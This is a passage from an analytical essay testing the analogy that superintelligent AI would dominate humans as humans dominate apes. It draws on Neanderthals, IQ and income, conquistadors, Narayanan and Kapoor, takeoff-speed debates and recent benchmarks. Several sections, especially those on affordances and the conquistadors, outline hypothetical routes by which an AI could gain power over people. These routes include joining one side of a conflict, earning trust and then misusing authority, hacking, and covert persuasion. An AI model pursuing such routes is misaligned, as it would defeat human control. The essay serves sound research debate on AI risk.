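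Differences in numbers and social life could also plausibly explain why Neanderthals died out. They seem to have lived in small, scattered groups. The DNA of a Neanderthal woman from the Altai mountains in Siberia showed that her parents were as closely related as half-siblings. In 2019 Krist Vaesen, a critic of Henrich's population models, and his colleagues simulated small Neanderthal populations and found that inbreeding, difficulty in finding mates and bad luck could together have been enough to drive them extinct, even if modern humans neither outwitted nor outfought them.

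Modern humans had also reached what is now Israel by about 100,000 years ago, but Neanderthals were living there some 40,000 years later. If modern brains alone guaranteed success, it is hard to see why that earlier expansion did not last. The Neanderthal case therefore gives little support to the idea that a more intelligent species always wins. It also does not establish that better organisation decided the outcome, because archaeologists know too little about how either group was organised.

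### Elephants and gnats

Most discussions of the first premise consider only humans and the species they dominate. Grace points out that animals of every level of intelligence live side by side. Elephants are much cleverer than gnats but do not rule them, and she thinks elephants have no obvious advantage in controlling the environment.

Her example refutes the general rule that the more intelligent of two species controls the other. Norton's theory of analogy needed a regularity covering both apes and AI, and that rule would have been the simplest candidate. Elephants and gnats rarely compete for the same things, though, so the example is weaker evidence about what happens when two species want the same land. She also understates how much elephants change their surroundings. They knock down trees, keep woodland open and dig for water that other animals drink. Most of this is a side effect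 of feeding and drinking, so elephants have a large influence on their surroundings without much control over them.

The example also leaves open the possibility that extra intelligence brings little control until a species can accumulate knowledge, and a great deal afterwards. If there is such a threshold, we could not learn what happens above it by comparing two species below it.

Humans are above any such threshold, yet they still struggle to control insects. Mosquitoes spread malaria, which kills around 600,000 people a year. Another insect, the screwworm fly, lays its eggs in the wounds of cattle, and the maggots eat living flesh. A female normally mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male she has no offspring. From the 1950s the United States bred flies in factories, sterilised them with radiation and released them in vast numbers. By the early 2000s it had worked with its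 southern neighbours to clear the fly as far south as Panama. Regular releases along Panama's border with Colombia kept the fly out until 2023, when it began spreading north again. The campaign needed an ingenious idea, but it also needed factories, money and agreements between governments.

### Income and elected office

Grace doubts that cleverer people have much more control than others, though we might expect them to if intelligence brings control. She reports that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are cleverer than average, but she describes the difference as slight. She adds that Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Mensa's members have no common purpose, however, so its lack of influence is mainly evidence that gathering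 clever people together achieves little by itself.

Her income figures match those of the economist Jay Zagorsky, who used a long-running survey of American baby boomers in *Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (2007). He estimated that each IQ point went with up to $616 more income a year, or about $18,500 for 30 points, but found no clear relationship between IQ and wealth. His estimates hold other factors constant, which can hide part of the effect of intelligence. For example, if clever people earn more because they stay longer in education, comparing people with the same education removes that advantage.

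A reader of Grace's post objected that very high earners have a disproportionate share of power and probably have IQs above 130. Swedish evidence suggests that their average is lower. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

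Dal Bó and colleagues used similar Swedish test scores in *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017) and found that both municipal politicians and members of parliament scored significantly higher on average than the population they represented. The difference remained when they compared politicians with their siblings, so family privilege cannot fully explain it. Intelligence therefore seems to help people win office, perhaps more than Grace's wording implies. But intelligence cannot explain why 349 members of parliament make laws for more than ten million people, many of whom are cleverer than they are. They can because other Swedes, including the police and the courts, accept the result of an election.

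Defenders of the premise often reply that people are too alike in intelligence for comparisons between them to be informative. This fits Bostrom's view that only minor changes separate a bonobo from a physicist. If all humans fall within a narrow range of intelligence, intelligence could explain little about which people gain control and still matter enormously across a wider range.

Grace anticipates this reply and uses chess to argue that the range of human ability is not narrow. She puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points on the Elo scale, which measures chess skill. The gap between amateur play and random moves is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, though she takes these figures from guesses on a website. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, so crossing the human range took decades.

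Elo ratings also show how decisive skill can be when nothing else differs. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>).

In chess, an Elo lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 2,000 points gives 0.99999, but both players start with the same pieces. A program can start without a knight and still beat most people, so skill can make up for some missing material. But no program could win with only a king, because a lone king cannot checkmate.

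Chess is therefore good evidence that people differ a lot in some mental skills, but poor evidence about how much such skills help someone who starts with few resources. We also can't extrapolate from the data on income, because IQ has no meaning far above the human range. Extending Zagorsky's highest estimate to an IQ of 1,000, for example, would give a meaningless prediction of an extra $554,000 a year, which many people already earn without controlling much.

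These studies also provide little evidence about the value of a minimum level of intelligence. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that extreme power may correlate less with skill with abstract concepts than with height. A reader asked in reply whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Such a person probably could not, which suggests that leaders need a fair amount of intelligence, even if any more helps them little.

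Patel, a podcast host, also explains why this question is hard to discuss if intelligence is defined as the ability to achieve one's goals, which is roughly Russell's definition. By that definition, Stalin might have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to work together. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

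He generalises this with a claim from the economist Garett Jones, that IQ predicts the success of nations much better than the success of individuals. Clever people's inventions and cooperation also benefit their neighbours. The national figures are weak evidence, however, because many of the test samples are of low quality and wealth can raise scores through better schooling and nutrition. Even if the claim is right and the gains from intelligence go largely to society as a whole, it doesn't establish which members of society control those gains.

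### Conquest without a gap in intelligence

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, has used three conquests from the early sixteenth century to argue that a small force can take control of a much larger society:

- **Hernán Cortés** landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, fell in 1521.
- **Francisco Pizarro** had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532.
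- **Afonso de Albuquerque** usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He took a series of ports on the Indian Ocean for Portugal, including Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511.

In a short talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argues that it is too simplistic to assume an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to carry out a military takeover. The conquistadors began with a tiny fraction of their opponents' power. He accepts that steel, horses and ships helped them, but doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment could have conquered Mexico. He thinks the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. Spaniards had already taken the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

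The most common objection is that disease explains much of the conquests. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac. An epidemic may also have killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac, whose sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso, and that even an empire reduced to a tenth of its strength would have been vastly stronger than a few hundred Spaniards. Critics answer that a society which loses most of its people also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls much further than its population. This answer is weaker for the Aztecs, because most of Mexico's population loss came in the century after the siege. Kokotajlo says that reading history books has not changed his overall opinion.

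The local allies are a bigger problem for the comparison. Afonso took Goa with the help of Timoji, a local privateer. Cortés's army at the siege was overwhelmingly Indigenous, with tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs, so it is misleading to say that 500 men conquered Mexico. The people of Tlaxcala wanted to defeat the Aztecs, and they ended up as subjects of Spain. This suggests that an AI could gain control by joining one side of a human conflict and making itself indispensable. If Cortés had fought alone, the comparison would instead suggest that an AI needed superior weapons.

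Kokotajlo also claims that the conquistadors had few failures, which is doubtful. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four survivors of his expedition reached Mexico City eight years later. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513. In Chile the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and kept most of their territory independent for more than two centuries. Their leader Lautaro had been a captive of the Spanish and knew how they fought. The Mapuche also had no emperor whom the Spanish could capture.

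States and armies can make humans harder to overpower than apes, but centralisation can also make a state easier to take over, because many people obey whoever holds its highest offices. While Pizarro held Atahualpa prisoner, he could issue orders through him. Gorillas have no common leader whose capture would give someone control of them all.

These cases confirm that control can change hands without a large gap in intelligence. We can learn less from them about what such a gap would add. The invaders' experience gave them an advantage in planning, and a much more intelligent AI might have a similar advantage without the experience. Or it might lack the practical knowledge of people that Cortés gained during his fifteen years in the Caribbean.

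### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people reason badly about advanced AI because they treat intelligence as a single thing. They propose dividing it into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Capability is roughly what a system can do, and they define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". They expect AI to become far more capable while control remains mostly with people and organisations.

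Part of their case is that people today can do much more than their ancestors could because they have better technology, including technology for thinking. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that human ability is not fixed by biology and rises when people get better tools, including AI. They therefore think we should compare an AI system with people who use AI, not with people working without it. Grace makes a similar point about art. An AI agent that made pictures would have been far faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one with an image generator in late 2022.

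They also argue that AI's effects depend on how people deploy it. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. For example, a program that becomes ten times better at medical diagnosis still can't prescribe drugs if the law allows only doctors to do so.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, asks how humans developed their technology if not through intelligence. Henrich's account of cumulative culture gives a partial answer, since useful techniques can build up without anyone understanding them. The reply also objects that comparing AI with "people acting with the help of AI" makes humans at least as intelligent by definition, because every improvement in AI counts for the human side too.

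The history of chess supports this objection. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted chess played by teams of a human and a computer, and for years such teams were stronger than any computer alone. According to the reply, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. The computer is choosing the moves when a person wins by doing whatever it recommends.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines dominate chess but attribute this to speed. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts these among their predictions that have already failed or soon will. It also counters the emphasis on speed with the example of protein structure prediction, where human methods levelled off at about 40% accuracy and the AI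 system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

AlphaFold does not gain control over biologists by making better predictions about proteins, so Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power holds even if they underestimate how capable AI will become. But a system that can persuade people could use that ability to gain power.

Their definition of power is also broader than control. An elephant that knocks down a tree modifies its environment, but nobody has to give way to it unless they wanted the tree. Philosophers distinguish "power to", the ability to bring something about, from "power over" someone else. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses this distinction to ask under what conditions AI systems would gain power at humans' expense. An AI that discovers a vaccine can increase both its own power to act and ours. He also points out that a group of humans might use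 AI systems to seize power from everybody else, which would disempower most of humanity without the AI ruling anyone.

### Affordances

Affordances are the access, rights, money and tools that others allow an agent to use. Grace notes that a modern person's power varies enormously with whether they have a job, whether others listen to them, and whether they are a citizen or the president. An AI system's power would also depend on its affordances, and people might grant it very few. They could refuse to let it own property, vote or sign contracts. If its earnings went to its owners, it could do valuable work for years without accumulating money.

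Distrust would add to this disadvantage. People can't easily check what an AI system values, so an employer might prefer a slightly less able human, or a simpler program, for any job where trust matters. Grace thinks employers might still use a much more capable system, because it could be worth the risk.

She also separates two assumptions behind the expectation that the more intelligent party will win in the long run. One is that whoever has more control now will have an even larger share later. The other is that a more intelligent party will increase its share even if it starts with less. She knows of no reason to accept either. They can also predict opposite outcomes, because humans start with nearly all the control and so would gain share under the first assumption but lose it to a more intelligent AI under the second.

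A simple model shows what the outcome depends on. Let *s* be an AI's share of all resources, and suppose that its resources grow faster than everyone else's by a constant rate *g*. The ratio of its share to the rest, *s*/(1 − *s*), then grows exponentially at rate *g*. If the AI starts with share *s*<sub>0</sub>, it will own half of everything after

*t* = ln((1 − *s*<sub>0</sub>)/*s*<sub>0</sub>) / *g*.

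The table uses invented numbers.

| Starting share | Time to reach half if *g* is 5% a year | Time to reach half if *g* is 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92 years | 23 years |
| 0.1% | 138 years | 35 years |

If the AI's starting share were one-tenth as large, it would take only 50% longer to catch up, because its share compounds. So if greater intelligence reliably produced faster growth, humans' head start would protect them surprisingly little. But the AI's share compounds only if it can keep and invest what it earns. If its owners take the proceeds, *g* is zero and the AI never catches up, however intelligent it is. The model also assumes that nobody responds, but people who saw an AI's share rising for decades could tax it, confiscate its assets or switch it off.

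Defenders reply that a sufficiently capable agent would not wait for people to give it the means to act. Cortés, for example, sailed even though the governor of Cuba had cancelled his commission. After landing, he founded a town, and its new council appointed him captain and chief justice in the king's name. When the governor sent Narváez with a larger force to arrest him, Cortés defeated the force and recruited most of its soldiers. He began with few rights and gained more by understanding Spanish law and what other people wanted.

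An AI could try similar methods. It might earn people's trust by doing good work, then use the authority they gave it for something else. It might offer one company or government an advantage over its rivals, so that any of them that kept restricting the AI would risk falling behind. It could also break into computers. Grace herself imagines very persuasive AI systems winning people over by claiming to be an oppressed minority. Even an unpaid system that writes advertisements might slip in a little material that serves its own ends.

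All of these methods need some initial access. An AI that nobody consults cannot persuade anyone, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* is too quick to say that computers can simply hire people, because hiring takes money and a legal way to pay. But owners have a strong reason to provide some access, since an AI system that can't read, send or change anything is worth little to them. The reply about acquiring affordances is therefore convincing against the idea that people could keep a superintelligence powerless and still get most of its benefits. It is less convincing as an argument that any given AI system would succeed. Cortés could easily have failed, and an AI caught trying might lose the affordances it already had.

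### A narrower first premise

The evidence supports a narrower version of the first premise, in which individual intelligence gave humans control of other species largely by enabling them to accumulate knowledge and coordinate in groups. In this version, their control increased as the groups became larger and better organised. This is closer to the AI Impacts blog's "cognitive and coordination abilities" than to the wiki's wording.

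A defender would therefore have to show that an AI could coordinate others and gain or keep resources, as well as out-think people. This might be easier for an AI than it was for early humans, because states, markets and companies already exist, and a message from the right account can move their money or soldiers. A system much better at planning than humans could become powerful by obtaining authority within these institutions, even if it never organised a society of its own. Its power would depend partly on which decisions people had already handed over to AI systems, and whether they could still take them back.

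## Whether the gap could open again above humans

If humans came to control other species largely by accumulating knowledge and coordinating in groups, a superintelligence might never gain as large an advantage over humans as humans have over other apes. Other apes had almost no accumulated knowledge when humans began to surpass them, but humans will already have writing, science and computers when a superintelligence appears.

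### From zero to one

The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, uses this point to argue that the comparison is deceptive. He thinks the two main differences between humans and chimpanzees today are that humans have a symbolic language that can represent complex concepts and technology that each generation improves. Chimpanzees have neither, so he regards both differences as steps from zero to one. People could go only once from having no physics to predicting the motion of the planets, though later physicists can make the predictions more accurate. Similarly, people once used only the energy they got from food and now use hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. Using still more would be an improvement of the kind they already make every year.

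Vinding infers that we could understand a superintelligence much better than chimpanzees understand us. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reply to the claim that future machines would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson thinks goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they cannot think abstractly at all, while people already have sciences of mind that apply to many possible minds. The writer Ramez Naam gives the example of a computer built around a star. We can already calculate how much it could compute and how long its messages would take to reach another star.

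Those calculations show the limits of what any such machine could do, but people who want to stay in control also need to predict what a particular machine will do. Someone who knows the rules of chess perfectly can predict that a strong program will beat them, but not which moves it will make. Vinding has a good answer to the claim that a superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to us as a logging concession is to a gorilla, but his answer does less to show that we could stop it.

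"Zero" is also slightly exaggerated. Kanzi the bonobo learned some symbols, and other animals' traditions build up a little. A bigger problem is that Vinding himself thinks most of the leap happened between early and modern humans, as culture developed over thousands of years. If so, the leap was a series of steps taken with much the same brains, and we have no particular reason to think the series has ended. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks why the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did, if accumulating knowledge was a threshold that humans crossed only once.

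Yudkowsky accepts that humans have crossed important thresholds, but doubts that such a young species is already "99% over a threshold rather than 10% or 0.03%". AI systems, for instance, might transfer whole skills perfectly, while people have to describe theirs in words. He says the best case against his view is that going from no sharing of knowledge to a little may matter more than going from a little to perfect sharing. A thousand individuals who pass on 1% of what they learn might outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing. But a thousand who share perfectly might do worse than a hundred million who share 1%.

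Some evidence about copying suggests that there is plenty of room above the human level. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how the value of culture depends on accurate copying. If each generation copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill lasts for an average of

1 / (1 − *p*)

generations. That is 10 generations when *p* is 90%, 20 when it is 95%, and 100 when it is 99%. Each step towards perfect copying is therefore worth more than the last, the opposite of the pattern in Yudkowsky's best case against himself. However, the formula assumes a single chain of learners with no backup. People already protect much of their knowledge by writing it down and teaching it to many students, so perfect copying would help most with skills that are hard to put into words.

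### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. He compares this to numerals. A system with a fixed list of symbols eventually runs out of numbers it can write, but our positional system can write every whole number, so no later system can write more. If human understanding is universal in a similar way, an AI could be faster than us or have a larger memory, but it could not understand anything that we could never understand. We could also use computers to increase our own speed and memory.

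Yudkowsky considers a similar idea, which he takes from a science-fiction novel by Greg Egan, and traces its appeal to the theory of computation. Any computer that can simulate a universal Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, can carry out any computation that other computers can, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky imagines someone who can't understand linear algebra but is immortal and never bored. This person could simulate John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape. They would get the right answers without understanding linear algebra any better, because the understanding would be on the tape.

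Deutsch could reasonably reply that explaining something is different from following rules on a tape. But then the theory of computation does not establish his claim, and he needs a separate argument that human explanation has no limits. Numerals show why that argument is hard to make. Positional numerals were universal for whole numbers, but people still had to extend them to write fractions. Similarly, we might be able to explain everything we have thought of asking about and still miss things we have no concepts for, though nobody has shown that such things exist.

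Even if Deutsch is right, differences in speed and memory could matter a lot. Suppose an AI justified a plan with an argument a billion steps long. Someone who checked one step every second, without sleeping, would finish after almost 32 years. They could understand every step and still finish too late to object. *Moravec's paradox*, from Epoch AI, points out that many language models can already read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them reasonably well. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than three hours just to read them.

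Yudkowsky's argument does not rely mainly on speed, and he notes that the dominant species on Earth isn't the one with the fastest neurons. But he thinks speed matters for discoveries that have to happen in order. Nobody could have invented the transistor before somebody discovered electricity, however many researchers were available. Faster thinkers could get through such a sequence sooner, at least until they had to wait for an experiment.

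### Headroom

An AI can do much better than humans at a task only if much better performance is possible. Grace calls this room for improvement "headroom" and points out that it varies widely between tasks.

| Kind of task | Example | Headroom above humans |
|---|---|---|
| People already perform about as well as possible | Tic-tac-toe | Little |
| People already get most of the value | Designing forks | Little |
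| Further improvement quickly becomes intractable | Predicting the weather far ahead | Little |
| Success depends on beating an opponent | Arguing a court case | Much, while the opponent is human |
| Thinking time sets the pace | Research that needs few experiments | Much |
| People use very inefficient methods | Mental arithmetic | Much |

Grace guesses there is a lot of room to do better than humans at the tasks that matter, but calls it an open question. She notes that people often reuse mental machinery for purposes it does not suit. For example, when she thinks about macroeconomics, she seems to use her intuitions about water.

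Weather forecasting is a good example of a task where greater ability brings small rewards. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small error in measuring today's weather grows until it ruins the forecast. If errors double every *d* days, a forecast that starts with error *e* and becomes useless at error *E* lasts for

*d* log<sub>2</sub>(*E*/*e*) days.

If a forecast's error doubles every *d* days, making the first measurement ten times as accurate extends the forecast by only about 3.3*d* days. With a hypothetical doubling time of two days, that is about a week, and a second tenfold improvement would add another week. If politics is similarly unpredictable, a superintelligence might not be able to foresee events much further ahead than people can. It might not need to, because it could adjust its plans as events unfolded.

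Vinding uses chess to question whether there is much room for improvement beyond the best humans. A beginner has an Elo rating of about 300, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate around 3,600. If these are right, Carlsen is nearly 2,600 points above the beginner but only about 700 below perfect play. People who picture Einstein just above the village idiot, with a vast range of possible minds above them both, would have expected the first gap to be smaller than the second.

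But a lead of 700 points is enough to win almost every time. Carlsen's expected score against a perfect player would be about 1.6%, equivalent to drawing one game in 32 and losing the rest. People competing for control also succeed by outdoing an opponent, so modest headroom could matter a great deal, at least between parties with similar resources.

### The argument from human evolution

Even if there is plenty of room above humans, AI systems might take a long time to fill it. Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that they could fill it quickly. His argument runs roughly as follows:

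1. Evolution improves brains inefficiently, through small genetic changes and without foresight.
2. It nevertheless kept improving the brains of human ancestors, with no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the one before.
3. The improvements did not require enormous brains. Human brains are only three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees.
4. Intelligence therefore did not become drastically harder to improve on the way to the human level, and we know of no reason why it should become so just above it.
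5. An AI that redesigned itself would become better at redesigning itself, so its progress should accelerate.

He supports the second step with an argument about energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were worth very little, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that saved the energy. But our ancestors' brains grew as they became more efficient, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used. Economists call this kind of increase in use after a gain in efficiency the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may use so much more of it that they spend more on it in total.

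Yudkowsky recognises that this reasoning has limits. We cannot tell from it how large the returns were. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, which suggests that the benefits of more brain tissue no longer outweighed the drawbacks by then. The reasoning also concerns reproductive success, which can differ from ability. Von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of extreme human intelligence, had only one child.

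The last step depends on feedback, which Yudkowsky compares to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to *k* further improvements of the same size. The process dies out if *k* is below 1, and if *k* is above 1 it grows until something else stops it. In a written discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky stresses how differently a reactor behaves at 0.999 and at 1.001.

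He is right about where the two processes end up, but how fast they get there also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. When *k* is 1.001, the rate doubles after about 693 rounds, which is less than twelve minutes if a round takes a second but more than thirteen years if it takes a week. A smarter AI might also speed up the growth by raising *k* or shortening the rounds. To predict a sudden leap, we would need to know how long AI research takes when AI systems do it, and we cannot learn that from evolution.

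### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the most influential reply in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He expects AI to transform the economy gradually by the standards of this debate, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He explains the rapid rise of humans, which looks like evidence against this view, by arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. It could therefore easily have missed simple changes that would have made them much better at all three. Natural selection doesn't favor traits for their future benefits, and it acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even if their group gains a lot.

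AI developers, on the other hand, try to make their systems useful. If a simple change would help a great deal, Christiano expects them to make it while their systems are still weak. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to open a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions overnight, which wouldn't have happened if the company had cared about profit from the start.

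Yudkowsky answered that the human case is still informative, whatever evolution was selecting for. Abilities that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be general enough for building nuclear plants. Evolution produced those abilities by adding relatively few genes to an ape, so some small changes to a mind must have very large effects, and AI researchers might find such a change too. He also doubts that a mind nearly equal to another would achieve nearly as much, since chimpanzees, he says, have perhaps 95% of the human brain's "tech" but nowhere near 10% of our impact on the environment.

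A blog post, *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, partly sides with Yudkowsky, concluding that human evolution is weak evidence for sudden progress in AI. It pictures evolution as a walker taking small steps across a landscape whose height represents intelligence. If the walker's altitude changes suddenly, the landscape must have cliffs, even if evolution was selecting for something other than intelligence. A commenter replied that evolution may have begun to select for general intelligence only very late, and may then have climbed a steep but continuous slope. Both accounts fit a fossil record in which the change took millions of years.

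Christiano's reply also depends on developers noticing what evolution missed, and Ngo doubts that they always will. Many researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limitations of such networks. Ngo assigns a probability of only 30% to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI, and 50% to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. A response to him, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, finds the second claim almost obvious, since humans evolved somehow, and says the real question is whether people would miss such changes. Ngo adds that developers often train a system on whatever is easy to measure and hope that its skills carry over to other tasks. The system's most valuable abilities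 might then appear as a side effect, as those of humans did.

Christiano's reply therefore weakens the evidence from apes without removing it. Alexander was persuaded that people should not give the comparison much weight, and Christiano himself still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Human evolution shows that a small change in design can have enormous consequences, but it can't show how likely AI developers are to stumble on such a change that everyone had long overlooked.

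### The bottleneck that culture removed

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) explains the human leap differently. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI suddenly becomes capable in many areas at once and the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often point to how quickly humans outgrew what evolution had built into them.

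Pope notes that an animal learns throughout its life, but when it dies nearly everything it learned is lost, and only its genes pass to the next generation. He estimates that a human brain makes at least two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a generation of twenty years, while evolution makes one. Once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they had learned, human knowledge could advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution. On this account, individual brains improved smoothly, and the sudden change came when people began to pass on learning that would otherwise have been lost.

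Pope argues that AI training has no comparable bottleneck. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and keeping only a slightly better design for the next attempt. They do train each new model from scratch, but each uses much more computing than the last, so reusing the old work would help only a little. For example, if every model used ten times as much computing as its predecessor, all the previous models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest one.

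AI systems may still lose some of what they learn. An AI agent that spends hours on a problem can discover useful things, but these disappear when its session ends unless somebody saves them. If AI systems became reliable enough to learn from one another's discoveries, their progress could speed up quite suddenly as they began to use knowledge they used to lose. Ngo's point about copying makes this more plausible, because the value of shared knowledge rises steeply as errors become rare.

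By Pope's figures, the human leap was so great because learning within a lifetime made about a billion updates for every one that evolution made. AI companies spend a lot on running their models, but nowhere near a billion times what they spend on training them. A release of stored-up learning in AI should therefore be much smaller than the human one, though it could still be large by the standards of ordinary technology.

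Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. He thinks AI systems might speed up AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contribute more than human researchers do. They might also deliberately collect new data to train themselves. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human leap, and easier to study in advance through experiments on existing systems. We should therefore look for evidence of a leap in AI research itself, where both processes would show up.

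### Strange intelligence

These arguments about rising curves all assume that intelligence can be measured. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea of a single scale running from animals through humans to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count.

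Whether a human or an AI ranks higher overall can depend on how much each skill counts. Suppose a human scores 5 for mathematics, 6 for planning and 9 for manual skill, while an AI scores 10, 7 and 2. The human wins by 20 points to 19 if all three count equally, but the AI wins by 29 to 25 if mathematics counts double, and neither result is the correct one.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, sometimes within the same field. They warn against judging a system from a single test. A high IQ score doesn't establish that a system has broad ability, because IQ tests were designed for humans, in whom the skills tested may go along with other skills. A ridiculous mistake doesn't prove that a system is stupid, either. Image classifiers can misidentify a picture after changes too small for a person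 to see, but people also fall for optical illusions.

If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, Bostrom's picture of AI as a train passing through Humanville Station is misleading, because there is no single point at which AI reaches the human level. His definition of superintelligence still works, because we can check it one domain at a time without adding up the scores. In the example, if the AI's manual skill rose from 2 to 9, it would be at least as good as the human at everything, and no choice of weights could put the human ahead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a mixture of strengths and weaknesses is much more likely.

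Humans are much weaker than chimpanzees and worse at climbing, but that has not protected chimpanzees from humans. An AI might likewise gain control over people while being bad at many things they do easily, provided it was good enough at the skills that decide who gets their way and could get people or machines to do the rest.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Recent AI systems have uneven abilities. In the Asterisk discussion *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan attributes much of this to how much harm errors do. An AI that researches a topic and drafts a report can be useful even if some of the report is wrong, while one that shops online can waste its user's money by making a mistake. Moravec suggested that abilities such as perception and movement are hard to reproduce because evolution had longer to refine them. Epoch AI thinks this is only part of the explanation, because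 basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do.

How good a system looks also depends on how much effort it can use. *Superhuman Isn't Well Specified* describes how OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 series, on which average online workers got about 64%. o3 generated as much text as 5,700 copies of *War and Peace* to do this, which cost more than most people earn in a year. People have since lost that price advantage. By 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% on the same series for about half a dollar per puzzle, and the ARC Prize Foundation verified the results.

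The foundation's newer test, ARC-AGI-3, puts AI systems in unfamiliar game-like environments without telling them the rules. People can solve all of the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation, reported 62.7% for Astra in September. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day when it ran with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing its working context, so some of a system's apparent weakness can come from the tools around it.

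On broader measures, progress has been fast but steadier. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with more than six months over the whole period since 2019. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

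Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. According to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, and Epoch's later figures show that it has risen by roughly 14 points a year since then. That one index can summarise so many tests suggests that AI abilities tend to improve together, which is some evidence against the view that intelligence is completely fragmented into separate abilities. But researchers chose these tests for AI, so the tests cannot be used to place humans, chimpanzees and AI systems on a common scale.

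Christiano and Yudkowsky could each find support in these figures. The broad index has risen fairly steadily since 2024, as Christiano would expect. On ARC-AGI-3, however, AI systems went from almost complete failure to a respectable score in six months. Yudkowsky argued that smooth progress in the underlying technology can produce sudden changes in the things people care about. If taking control requires several abilities at once, a steady rise in each might give little warning before an AI is good enough at all of them.

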